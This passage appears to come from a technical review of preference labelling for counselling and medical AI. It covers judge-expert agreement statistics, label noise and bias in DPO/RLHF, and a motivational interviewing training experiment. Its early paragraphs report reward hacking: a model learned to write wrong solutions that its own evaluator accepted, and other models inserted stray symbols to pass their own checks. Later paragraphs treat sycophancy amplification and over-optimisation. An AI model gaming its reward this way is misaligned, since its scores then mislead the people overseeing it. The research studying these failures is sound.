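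This is most plausible when the judge can check a reply against something definite. A model can trace a short program through a few inputs even if it would have struggled to write it. In medicine, a rubric can make the task similarly concrete. If a physician has written the criterion "warns that tolerance has fallen", the judge only has to check whether the reply includes that warning. Even a model that usually gets tolerance wrong could then label the mixed pairs correctly, provided it follows the rubric.

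Retrieved guidelines and reference answers can serve the same purpose. *RSIMed* (2026), which grounds medical self-training in retrieved material, has a judge grade every answer against a reference. Comparisons with the reference determine 80% of the reward, and the remaining 20% depends only on whether the answer follows the required format.

Someone still has to anticipate the error, because if the rubric had no criterion on tolerance, the judge's labels would reflect the model's own error. Many counselling skills also have nothing that definite to check. Whether a reply is attuned to the client at that moment depends on the whole conversation, and adding a criterion for attunement does not make it easy to recognise.

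Even an initial advantage in judging can disappear during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve reasoning problems by answering questions about its own solutions. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while its reward kept climbing, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept as correct. Supplying the evaluator with the true answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in open-ended writing, where models trained on their own checks began inserting stray symbols into stories.

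*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that no self-rewarding method can reliably improve a model in a single round if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over a very large number of responses.

### Self-judgement in specialised systems

Few specialised dialogue systems have trained on their own judgements. The closest published examples are a medical model and an emotional-support model, and neither follows the self-rewarding loop exactly.

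Ye, Yue and colleagues trained the medical model, a Qwen3-32B system, on 4,000 of HealthBench's easier conversations, using reinforcement learning on numerical scores rather than preference pairs. The model graded each of its own replies against an average of 11 criteria prepared by physicians and received the points for those it judged the reply to have met. After training, GPT-4.1 scored it at 0.500 on the harder conversations, up from 0.147 and above GPT-5's 0.462. When a frozen copy of the original model did the grading during training, the score was 0.446, lower than when the grader was updated along with the model.

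An outside model assigned these scores, so the improvement doesn't depend on the trained model scoring itself leniently. But the training and test conversations both came from HealthBench, and the trained model may have learned what the benchmark's rubrics tend to reward. Its answers also became longer and less clear. Training on synthetic examples instead produced a smaller improvement, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the physicians' criteria.

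In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a reply, summarised the user's personality and emotional state, and then rewrote the reply to suit them. The rewrite became the chosen response and the first attempt became the rejected one. This is labelling by construction, because the model never compared the two. If a rewrite added a wrong guess about the user's feelings, the method would reward the guess unless a filter caught it.

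Four graduate students who talked to the models preferred the trained versions to the starting one, and 50 undergraduates gave them higher ratings. None of these raters took part as a therapist, so the results show that students liked the replies better but don't establish that the replies gave better emotional support. The researchers also tried human-written and GPT-4o replies as the chosen responses. After two rounds, all three sources led to similar word overlap with human reference replies, but the researchers consider such measures a poor guide to quality in emotional support. As in the self-rewarding loop, the chosen and rejected replies became more alike with each round.

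Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, describe a Persian medical question-answering model that learned partly by correcting itself. It was trained on multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirectly relevant to dialogue. When the 8-billion-parameter starting model, Aya-Expanse, got a question wrong, its answer became the rejected response. The researchers obtained the chosen response in one of two ways. In "expert-guided synthesis", a DeepSeek reasoning model received the correct answer and wrote an explanation. In "iterative self-correction", DeepSeek pointed out the error without revealing the answer, and Aya-Expanse tried again. A correct second attempt became the chosen response.

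The "expert" is DeepSeek, a language model that also wrote the critiques for self-correction. The labels came from the answer key, so the model being trained never scored its own answers. Roughly 550 of the 11,000 pairs came from self-correction, and the rest came from DeepSeek's explanations. The researchers do not report how often the model tried to correct itself, so the small number of self-corrected pairs does not show that it rarely succeeded. A correct second attempt could also be luck, because a random guess among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time.

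The resulting model, Gaokerena-R, scored 53.0% on translated medical questions, compared with 46.6% for Aya-Expanse, the model it started from. But Gaokerena-R reasoned step by step and answered each question five times, with a vote deciding the result, while Aya-Expanse answered directly and once. When Gaokerena-R also answered directly and once, it scored 46.3%, slightly below Aya-Expanse. In another test, which allowed each model up to three attempts, Gaokerena-R was more likely to find the right answer, so the training may have helped its reasoning. Ghassabi and colleagues did not train a model on the self-corrected pairs alone, so any benefit could have come entirely from DeepSeek's explanations.

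## How far experts and models agree

Counselling replies have no answer key, unlike the exam questions used for Gaokerena, so developers usually check a model's labels by reporting how often they match an expert's. Published agreement rates range from about 60% to more than 90%, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model is doing well.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same reply. Its weakness is that two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and rescales the rest:

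$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two labelled independently, each with their own habits. If one labeller picks reply A in a share $a$ of the pairs and the other in a share $b$, then

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose a judge model and a therapist label the same 100 pairs, each picks A half the time, and they agree on 70. We would expect them to agree on 50 by chance, so they agreed on 20 more than expected, out of a possible 50 more. Kappa is this fraction, $(0.7 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$.

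Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one option nearly always wins. Let A be the reply from a newly trained model and B the reply from its old version, and suppose both labellers choose A in 90 of 100 pairs. They agree on 82 pairs, 81 of them for A and one for B. Labelling independently at the same rates would also produce 82 matches on average, so kappa is 0. A few pairs can also change kappa considerably. If the two labellers had agreed on three B pairs instead of one, while still choosing A 90 times each, agreement would be 86% and kappa 0.22.

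Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average of $a$ and $b$. On evenly split choices this is 0.5, so 70% agreement still gives 0.4. In the lopsided example with 82 matches, chance agreement falls to 0.18 and AC1 is 0.78. AC1 is high when both labellers lean strongly the same way, even if they pick out different exceptions. Agreement on the exceptions matters if the model is to label individual pairs, and kappa is high only when the labellers agree on them.

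### Why the experts' own agreement matters

Even a perfect judge would not match a fallible expert every time. Suppose each pair has one right label, each therapist finds it 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two therapists agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

of pairs. A judge that was always right would agree with each therapist 85% of the time, more often than they agree with each other. One that matched each of them 75% of the time would be about as good as another therapist. At 65%, it would be right on only about 71% of pairs.

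A reported agreement of 70% could therefore describe a poor judge tested against consistent experts or a good judge tested against inconsistent ones. However, therapists who trained together may share mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates how often they are right. Some response pairs may also have no single right label.

### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of judge models against specialists, reported in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and wrote 25 client questions for each field. GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 each wrote a reply to every question. The experts and GPT-4, the judge model, chose the better reply overall, answered two narrower questions about qualities such as accuracy or clarity, and explained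 their choices. The researchers later asked ten lay people per field which reply was better overall.

| Agreement on the better reply overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, plain prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people, plain prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Judge and lay people, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

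Under the assumptions of the previous example, the dietitians would be right about 85% of the time and the judge with the expert persona about 75%. For mental health, the figures would be 83% for the experts and 71% for the judge. The judge was worse than a second expert, but by less than a reader might guess from its 68% and 64% agreement with experts alone.

The expert persona, an instruction to judge as a dietitian or clinical psychologist would, appeared to help only slightly. Each field had 25 pairs, so one extra match would raise agreement by four points if each pair counted once. On the narrower questions, the persona sometimes lowered agreement. Agreement with the psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%, though each figure is based on only about ten questions.

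The model judge agreed more with lay people than with experts, which Szymanski and colleagues attribute to its training on lay preferences. This would be a serious fault in a model that labels specialised dialogue, because lay raters can miss problems that the labels should penalise.

Judging by their written explanations, the experts and GPT-4 differed in how they assessed harm and clarity. One psychologist called a reply harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had on the basis of a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems of this kind and praised replies for following the instruction. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts wanted plain language and a length the client could take in. Another psychologist preferred a short reply because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless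 worry. GPT-4's explanations are weaker evidence than the experts' because the researchers asked the model to explain its choices only after it had made them.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. Developers can still test newer model judges for the same faults, especially for rating responses higher for detail that a client doesn't need.

### A judge that always gave the same answer

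A more recent comparison, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (February 2026), appears to show a model judge outperforming clinicians. GPT-5 played 50 patients whose profiles came from a survey of people with recent mental health conditions, and a majority vote among them decided which of two replies was better. One reply came from a Mistral model trained for therapy and the other from the same model before training. Six licensed clinicians then compared 100 of the pairs without knowing which model had written which reply.

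Excluding ties, the judge matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of overall preferences. A single clinician matched the majority of the other five on 65.5%. On safety, the single clinician agreed with the majority more often than the judge did, at 80.0% compared with 71.6%.

The 70.3% agreement on overall preference is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 chose the trained model in every one of those pairs. The clinicians' majority agreed with it in 64 pairs, which implies that the majority named a winner in 91 pairs and preferred the untrained model in the other 27. Always picking the trained model, without reading either reply, would also score 70.3%. Cohen's kappa is therefore 0, while the formula for AC1 gives about 0.60. The researchers favour AC1 because kappa drops sharply when one option dominates. But the kappa of 0 is informative here, because GPT-5 identified none of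 the 27 pairs in which the majority preferred the untrained model.

Always choosing the overall favourite could beat individual clinicians because the clinicians hardly agreed among themselves. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.048 with ties as a third option. GPT-5's firm preference for the trained model is unsurprising, because GPT-5 had labelled the model's training pairs while role-playing other patients from the same survey.

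The researchers conclude that their judge can stand in for experts at scale. The evidence supports using the judge to choose between two models, since it and the clinicians both favoured the trained one, but not using its overall preferences to label individual pairs.

On safety, GPT-5's choices were split about 54 to 46, so always giving the same answer cannot explain the agreement. The clinicians were also more consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.184, and one of them predicted the other clinicians' verdict better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 may have done worse partly because it was playing patients, who may not notice the risks that clinicians have learned to look for.

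The judge generally matched the clinicians more often when the clinicians agreed more with each other. For overall preference, the judge always chose the trained model, so this pattern can only mean that the clinicians agreed more with each other when they favoured that model.

### Agreement by quality

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with experts on seven qualities. Three experts with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 single-message conversations on five-point scales. Four judge models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored the same replies.

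For scores rather than choices, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which has two versions. Suppose an expert scores three replies 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version is 1, because the order and spacing are the same. The absolute-agreement version is 0.67, because each of the judge's scores is one point too high. The consistency version is more relevant to preference pairs, because subtracting one reply's score from another's cancels a constant excess.

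| Quality | Experts' average for each of nine models, lowest to highest | Consistency with experts, lowest to highest judge | Judges' average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Helpfulness | 3.20 to 4.72 | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
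| Understanding | 4.07 to 4.89 | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 4.08 to 4.89 | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are fairly dependable on guidance and informativeness, less certain on empathy, and unreliable on safety and relevance. The narrow range of the experts' scores in the table may partly explain the last result. The experts considered nearly all the replies safe, so the models' averages for safety differed by only half a point, and small errors could easily change their ranking. The narrow range can't be the full explanation, because the experts' scores for understanding varied as little as those for relevance, yet two of the four judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini, did much better on understanding. A fairer test of safety judgements would include many more unsafe replies. Until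 someone runs one, the low figures are a reason to keep using experts for safety labels, but they don't prove that the judges can't recognise unsafe replies.

The high figures also need careful reading, because the researchers averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before calculating consistency. A figure of 0.95 therefore means that a judge ranks whole models much as the experts do. Averaging largely cancels errors on single replies, but a preference label depends on single replies. When judges scored guidance, one of the two qualities with the best results, their score for a reply typically differed from the experts' by 1 to 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Some of that difference was general leniency, which wouldn't change which reply won, but the rest could reverse the label when two replies have close scores.

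The estimates are also uncertain because there were so few models to rank. GPT-4o's consistency on safety was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.86.

### High scores for nearly everything

Lenient scoring is more harmful when it pushes good and bad replies towards the same score. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic motivational interviewing sessions with six language models. GPT-5-Nano scored the sessions on six qualities, and two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology scored 120 of them on the same five-point scales.

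The experts agreed well on adherence to motivational interviewing, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.79. But GPT-5-Nano's adherence scores correlated with the experts' at only about 0.11. Disagreement among the experts cannot easily explain this gap, although it might explain the one in the psychotherapy study.

GPT-5-Nano gave uniformly high marks for adherence. Its own sessions averaged more than 4.5 out of 5, although by the study's count only 7% of the questions in them were open, against a recommended 70%. Self-preference does not seem to be the cause. When Meng and colleagues had GLM-5, a model from another developer, score the same sessions, it gave higher scores than GPT-5-Nano on five of the six qualities, and its adherence scores correlated at only 0.17 with the experts'. Both models agreed more closely with the experts on whether the conversation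 made progress, with correlations of 0.43 for GPT-5-Nano and 0.54 for GLM-5. Meng and colleagues suggest that progress is easier to observe in a transcript than faithful use of a counselling technique.

When nearly every session gets a 4 or a 5, the narrow range of scores partly explains low correlations. But a judge that scored replies this way would still leave many pairs tied.

*Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a panel of four model judges. Seven models generated synthetic sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. For 35 of these sessions, two therapists and the panel rated the simulated therapist's skills out of 18. The therapists' averages for the seven models ranged from 11.3 to 15.3, while the panel's ranged only from 15.8 to 16.8. Both ranked the same model last, but the therapists ranked the panel's second-placed model second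 from last. The judges' scores correlated more strongly with one another than with the therapists', so agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right.

The widest gap between experts and models comes from law. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and applicants for membership must write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models took the 2025 examination under its normal time limits. The official committee marked their judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them using the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis.

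| Model that wrote the judgment | Total out of 100, committee | Total out of 100, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions out of 30, committee | Use of legal provisions out of 30, GPT-4o | Language out of 10, committee | Language out of 10, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

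The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. Their scores were closest on language and furthest apart on the law, where the committee found irrelevant, misapplied or non-existent provisions. Even the committee had found the texts convincing at first glance, and it warned that such fluency could mislead inexperienced lawyers.

These scores would look much better if they were converted to preference labels. The three judgments form three pairs, and GPT-4o and the committee agree on two of them (67%), since both place GPT-4.1 and Claude above Bielik. A developer who checked only the labels might never notice that GPT-4o had missed every legal error. Requiring a minimum score for chosen responses would not help, because all three texts would qualify. The experiment covers only one case and one judge model that was already becoming outdated in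 2025, so it cannot show how a current model would mark the paper, but it does show that good criteria and a model answer do not guarantee expert marking.

### Two therapists and one parent

Experts' choices can also conflict when nobody has made an obvious mistake. In another part of their study, Vu and colleagues had therapists choose between single replies to difficult messages. In one message, a parent says their adult daughter has asked for space because the parent is too involved in her life. The parent asks whether this is fair after years of support, and whether to wait for her to come back around.

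One reply acknowledges the parent's uncertainty and asks what being "involved" means to them. The other points out that the daughter is an adult with a right to make her own choices, suggests respecting her wishes while staying supportive, and asks how the parent might create a healthier balance.

The first therapist chose the exploratory reply because the other resembled psychological education, and thought a therapist should learn why a client has come for help before offering answers. The second therapist chose the reply about boundaries. This therapist found the exploratory reply gentler and would probably have preferred it if they had known more about the parent's beliefs, but thought a clear statement might be more useful than gentleness if the parent had trouble respecting other people's limits. Ideally, the second therapist would have made the point about boundaries first and then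 asked the exploratory question.

Calling one of these choices an error would be hard to justify. A more useful definition of an error is a label that the therapist would withdraw on a second look, perhaps because they had misread a reply or lost concentration. Developers can estimate how common such errors are by asking therapists to label some pairs again. Adding raters helps with disagreement caused by these errors, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

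Part of this disagreement looks like a difference between schools of therapy. The first therapist's objection rests on a view of what therapy is, and more information about the parent might not change it. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their experts came from different therapeutic orientations. Repeated labelling would reveal such a difference as a steady pattern, but adding raters doesn't settle which school is right. The developers have to decide which method their system should use, then recruit raters trained in it.

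The second therapist's reasoning suggests that context was missing. A short case history might have changed that choice. If disagreement falls when therapists receive such histories, they had to guess when they labelled the original pairs. A developer could then add the histories, or reject both replies and have a therapist write one that works without a history.

Vu and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote. This gives every pair a label, but records a two-to-one decision the same way as a unanimous one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that two in three therapists prefer should have a reward $\log 2$, or about 0.69, higher than the alternative. With a single hard label, training keeps widening the gap without that limit.

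The result of a vote also depends on who is on the panel. If four of five labellers practise cognitive behavioural therapy, they can outvote the fifth wherever schools of therapy differ, and the fifth labeller's approach disappears from the data. A warning from the only clinician who notices a danger is lost in the same way. In the parent's case, the vote would also discard the second therapist's suggestion for combining the two replies, which may have been the best answer anyone gave. Keeping the individual votes and reasons would preserve all of this with little extra work.

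### Why reported figures differ so much

The choice of pairs probably has the largest effect on agreement. Suppose a judge and an expert agree on 95% of pairs with an obvious winner and 55% of close ones. Their overall agreement is 65% if a quarter of the pairs are obvious, and 89% if 85% are. This helps to explain why therapists accepted 88.5% of PsyCoPref's labels, which covered only pairs whose scores were at least one point apart. It also helps to explain why individual practitioners accepted 86% to 94% of the labels in PRMB, where one reply in each pair had a deliberate fault. Szymanski and colleagues used unfiltered replies from two general models and found agreement between 60% and 70%.

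The way ties are handled can change the agreement rate by several percentage points. In the psychotherapy study, agreement on overall preference was 70.3% without the nine pairs that had no majority verdict from the clinicians. Counting them as mismatches would lower it to 64%. Forcing a choice has a less predictable effect, because labellers with no real preference have to guess, and about half of their guesses will match by chance.

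Agreement also depends on the criterion, and the effect can differ between professions. With its plain prompt, Szymanski and colleagues' judge agreed with psychologists on 80% of questions about accuracy but only 60% of overall choices. With dietitians, it agreed on 56% of accuracy questions and 64% of overall choices. The researchers suggest that conflicting dietary advice in the training data may explain the result for dietitians. Agreement on one criterion in one profession is therefore a poor guide to agreement on other criteria or in other professions.

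A judge's agreement rate is higher when it is compared with the majority vote of a panel than with one expert. Suppose each expert is right 75% of the time, a judge is right 80% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. The judge then agrees with a single expert on 65% of pairs, with the majority of three experts on 71%, and with the majority of five on 74%. Agreement rises, even though the judge's accuracy stays the same, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than a single expert. This effect doesn't raise PsyCoPref's 88.5%, which averages two therapists' individual agreement rates.

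## What wrong or one-sided labels do to the trained model

An agreement rate shows roughly how many labels are wrong, but not what the wrong ones have in common, which matters more for training. Random errors largely cancel out over many pairs, but if the errors keep favouring the same kind of reply, the model learns that preference just as it learns the correct ones.

### Random errors

Suppose nine in ten competent counsellors would prefer reply A to reply B, and careless labelling then reverses 20% of all labels at random. If $p$ is the true preference and $\epsilon$ the share of labels reversed, the share that favours A is

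$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two replies is the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the label favours the right reply. When $p$ falls from 0.90 to 0.74, the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The trained model learns a preference about half as strong, but it still favours the right reply, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

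Random errors in labels mainly increase the amount of data needed for training. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. They found that when the preferred and rejected cases are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of labels reversed. By that formula, training needs 2.8 times as many pairs with 20% of labels reversed as with clean labels, and 25 times as many with 40% reversed.

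They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements about an AI's attitudes, reversing between none and half of the labels. Accuracy held up over a wide range of error rates on a topic where the model's internal representations of the two sides were far apart, but declined at much lower error rates on a topic where they were close together. Two competent counselling replies that differ mainly in tact probably resemble the second case.

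Experiments with longer responses show a similar loss of strength. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset and then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs, which left about a third of the labels wrong. A small model trained with DPO on these labels to write positive film reviews beat its starting model in 84% of comparisons, compared with 96% when all the labels were correct. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every training method got worse on a safety dataset with up to 30% of labels reversed, and that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the wrong labels.

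If developers know the error rate, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version of DPO. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the same pair with its label reversed, the robust loss is

$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,\mathcal{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}$$

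On average, this has the same effect as replacing the observed preference $p'$ with $(p'-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. In the example, $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6$ gives back the original 0.9.

Newer methods are designed to find reversed labels and give them less weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, and its win rate did not fall as the error rate rose. They also prove that, with a single label per pair, a method can find every reversed label only if the reward gaps are large, and that the gap required grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. When two responses have similar rewards, an unexpected label may be a mistake or a reasonable minority view, and a single label isn't enough to tell which.

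### Errors with a common direction

Now take a judge model that is right on 96% of ordinary pairs but on only 30% of pairs that involve a hidden risk, such as the lost tolerance of the man going to the wedding. If a tenth of all pairs involve such a risk, its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.894$$

That is close to the rate at which therapists accepted PsyCoPref's labels, and a developer might reasonably be pleased with it, even though in 10,000 pairs, 700 of the 1,000 labels on hidden risks favour the dangerous reply. Collecting 100,000 pairs from the same judge would only make the wrong preference more certain, because 7,000 of the 10,000 labels on hidden risks would still favour the dangerous reply.

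The correction for random errors makes this worse. Suppose experts check a sample and find the overall error rate of 10.6%, and the developers use that rate in the robust loss. In the risky pairs, the correction lowers the safe reply's share of the labels from 30% to $(0.30 - 0.106)/(1 - 0.212)$, or about 25%. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, so it treats some of the few correct labels in the risky pairs as mistakes.

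Mislabelled pairs do more harm when they share a feature the model can detect. If the dangerous replies are typically warm and permissive, the model can learn to prefer such replies whenever a client proposes something risky. If they have no detectable feature in common, what the model learns from the other pairs may carry over and limit the damage.

Real labels usually contain a mixture of the two kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so mistakes are concentrated in the hard cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' condition while working can bias their choices in a consistent direction, and that raters who share working conditions may share the bias. Experiments with randomly reversed labels don't test for this. Xia and colleagues study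 biased AI judges, but even they simulated the bias with random reversals, so their 84% is weak evidence about a judge that consistently misjudges the same kinds of response.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A shared bias can be tiny in the labels and large in the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a preference that moves from 0.50 to 0.53. In Bradley-Terry terms, the favoured kind of reply gains a reward advantage of 0.12. The best possible model under the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by

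$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If three raters in a hundred change their minds and training reaches the optimum, the odds of one style of reply over the other rise by a factor of 1.27 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 3.3 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Let $q$ be the share of the starting model's replies that show the behaviour, and $\Delta$ the average reward of those replies minus that of the rest. When the penalty is strong, the change in $q$ after training is approximately

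$$\frac{q\,(1-q)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

The sign of $\Delta$ determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time and close to zero when it almost never does. A biased label therefore does the most damage on questions where the model already behaves inconsistently, and labels that penalise a fault have little effect on a model that rarely shows it.

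Even with an unbiased labeller, a reward model misjudges some replies because it learns from a limited number of pairs. As training pushes the dialogue model harder towards high scores, the highest-scoring replies are increasingly ones that the reward model has overrated. In this process, called over-optimisation, quality first rises and then stalls or falls while the score keeps climbing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the amount of preference data limits the gain. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from them. The researchers then had each small model pick its favourite from up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, and the large model scored the pick. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far the dialogue model may drift from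 its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. A few thousand counselling pairs support a modest amount of optimisation, and loosening the penalty won't increase that amount.

The pattern persisted when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. This is reassuring only about random error, because the noise favoured neither side and the model that supplied the labels also measured the result. If that model had been wrong about counselling, the same curve would have shown steady improvement by its mistaken standard.

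### Sound labels from a one-sided set

A dataset can also mislead even when its individual labels are defensible. Chen and colleagues' motivational interviewing experiment is the clearest test of this in counselling, because its training sets differed only in which failure the rejected replies showed.

The experiment used AnnoMI, a corpus of 133 counselling demonstrations annotated by experts. The researchers found 452 points at which a client argues against changing. They split these into 298 for training, 142 for testing and 12 for development, with no topic in more than one group. A judge model scored candidate replies from 0 to 3 on persistence and on attunement. A reply that scored at least 2 on both counted as good practice. High attunement with low persistence counted as capitulation, and the reverse as confrontation.

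A different, unrelated model family was used to generate the scripted replies, label the training data and evaluate the results, so no model evaluated its own work. The evaluating model compared a trained model's reply with the untrained model's, shown in random order, and chose the better one on each quality. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The researchers repeated the training against confrontation three times on each of three models.

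| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's replies that confront | 35% | 60% | 24% |
| Untrained model's replies that capitulate | 8.5% | 3% | 7% |
| *Trained against confrontation* | | | |
| Persistence win rate | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| Attunement win rate | 61% | 51% | 55% |
| *Trained against capitulation* | | | |
| Persistence win rate | 52% | 47% | 43% |
| Attunement win rate | 53% | 46% | 51% |
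| Training pairs | 499 | 20 | 47 |

Training against confrontation reduced persistence on all three models and in all nine runs. It improved attunement on Qwen3 and Llama, but not measurably on Qwen2.5. In the earlier example of the client who drinks five or six beers in an evening, the untrained Qwen3 wrote the warning, whereas the version trained against confrontation wrote the concession.

The models changed in different ways. Qwen3 used directive phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" in 22% of its replies, down from 31%, while reflections stayed about as common. Llama's replies became shorter, and the share containing a reflection rose from 54% to 66%.

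Training against capitulation changed little, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how rarely the models capitulate. Shapira and colleagues' formula partly supports this explanation. For Qwen3, $q(1-q)$ is 0.23 for confrontation and 0.08 for capitulation, so an equal reward difference would move capitulation about a third as far as confrontation. But the formula doesn't predict the losses of persistence, which were nearly the same in a model that confronts 60% of the time and one that confronts 24% of the time.

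The sets for Qwen2.5 and Llama were also too small to show much, so only Qwen3 had a fair test. With 20 pairs, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, Qwen2.5 received at most six updates. Llama may even have lost some persistence, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

### What caused the loss of persistence

Several variants of the experiment on Qwen3 help to narrow down the cause.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
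|---|---|---|
| One added sentence in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
| Imitating the chosen replies only | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against both failures equally | 42% | 58% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| The same, with labels from another judge | 41% | 58% |
| The same, with $\beta$ at 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 26% | 73% |

The added sentence addressed both failures by instructing the model to reflect the client's position and honour their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. It improved attunement far more than any of the training did and had no statistically significant effect on persistence. Greater attunement therefore doesn't have to reduce persistence much. The prompt may still reduce it somewhat, though, because the uncertainty around its 45% extends from 37% to 53%.

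Chen and colleagues conclude from this comparison that optimising against confrontation causes the loss of persistence. However, a model that only imitated the chosen replies, and never saw a confrontational one, lost at least as much persistence, which complicates that conclusion. The chosen replies may be part of the cause. They needed a persistence score of only 2, whereas the untrained Qwen3 averaged 2.92 on the test conversations, so imitating some of them could have made the model less persistent. Training against capitulation used the same chosen replies without this loss, perhaps because learning to avoid its rejected replies encouraged persistence.

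An even mixture of both failures did not solve the problem either. As the researchers raised the share of rejected replies that were confrontational from none to all in five steps, persistence fell at every step, from 52% to 40%. They recommend training against both failures, but their own mixed set only produced a result partway along the same trade-off. It might be better to match the balance of rejected replies to the model's actual faults, and to require chosen replies to score at the top on both qualities.

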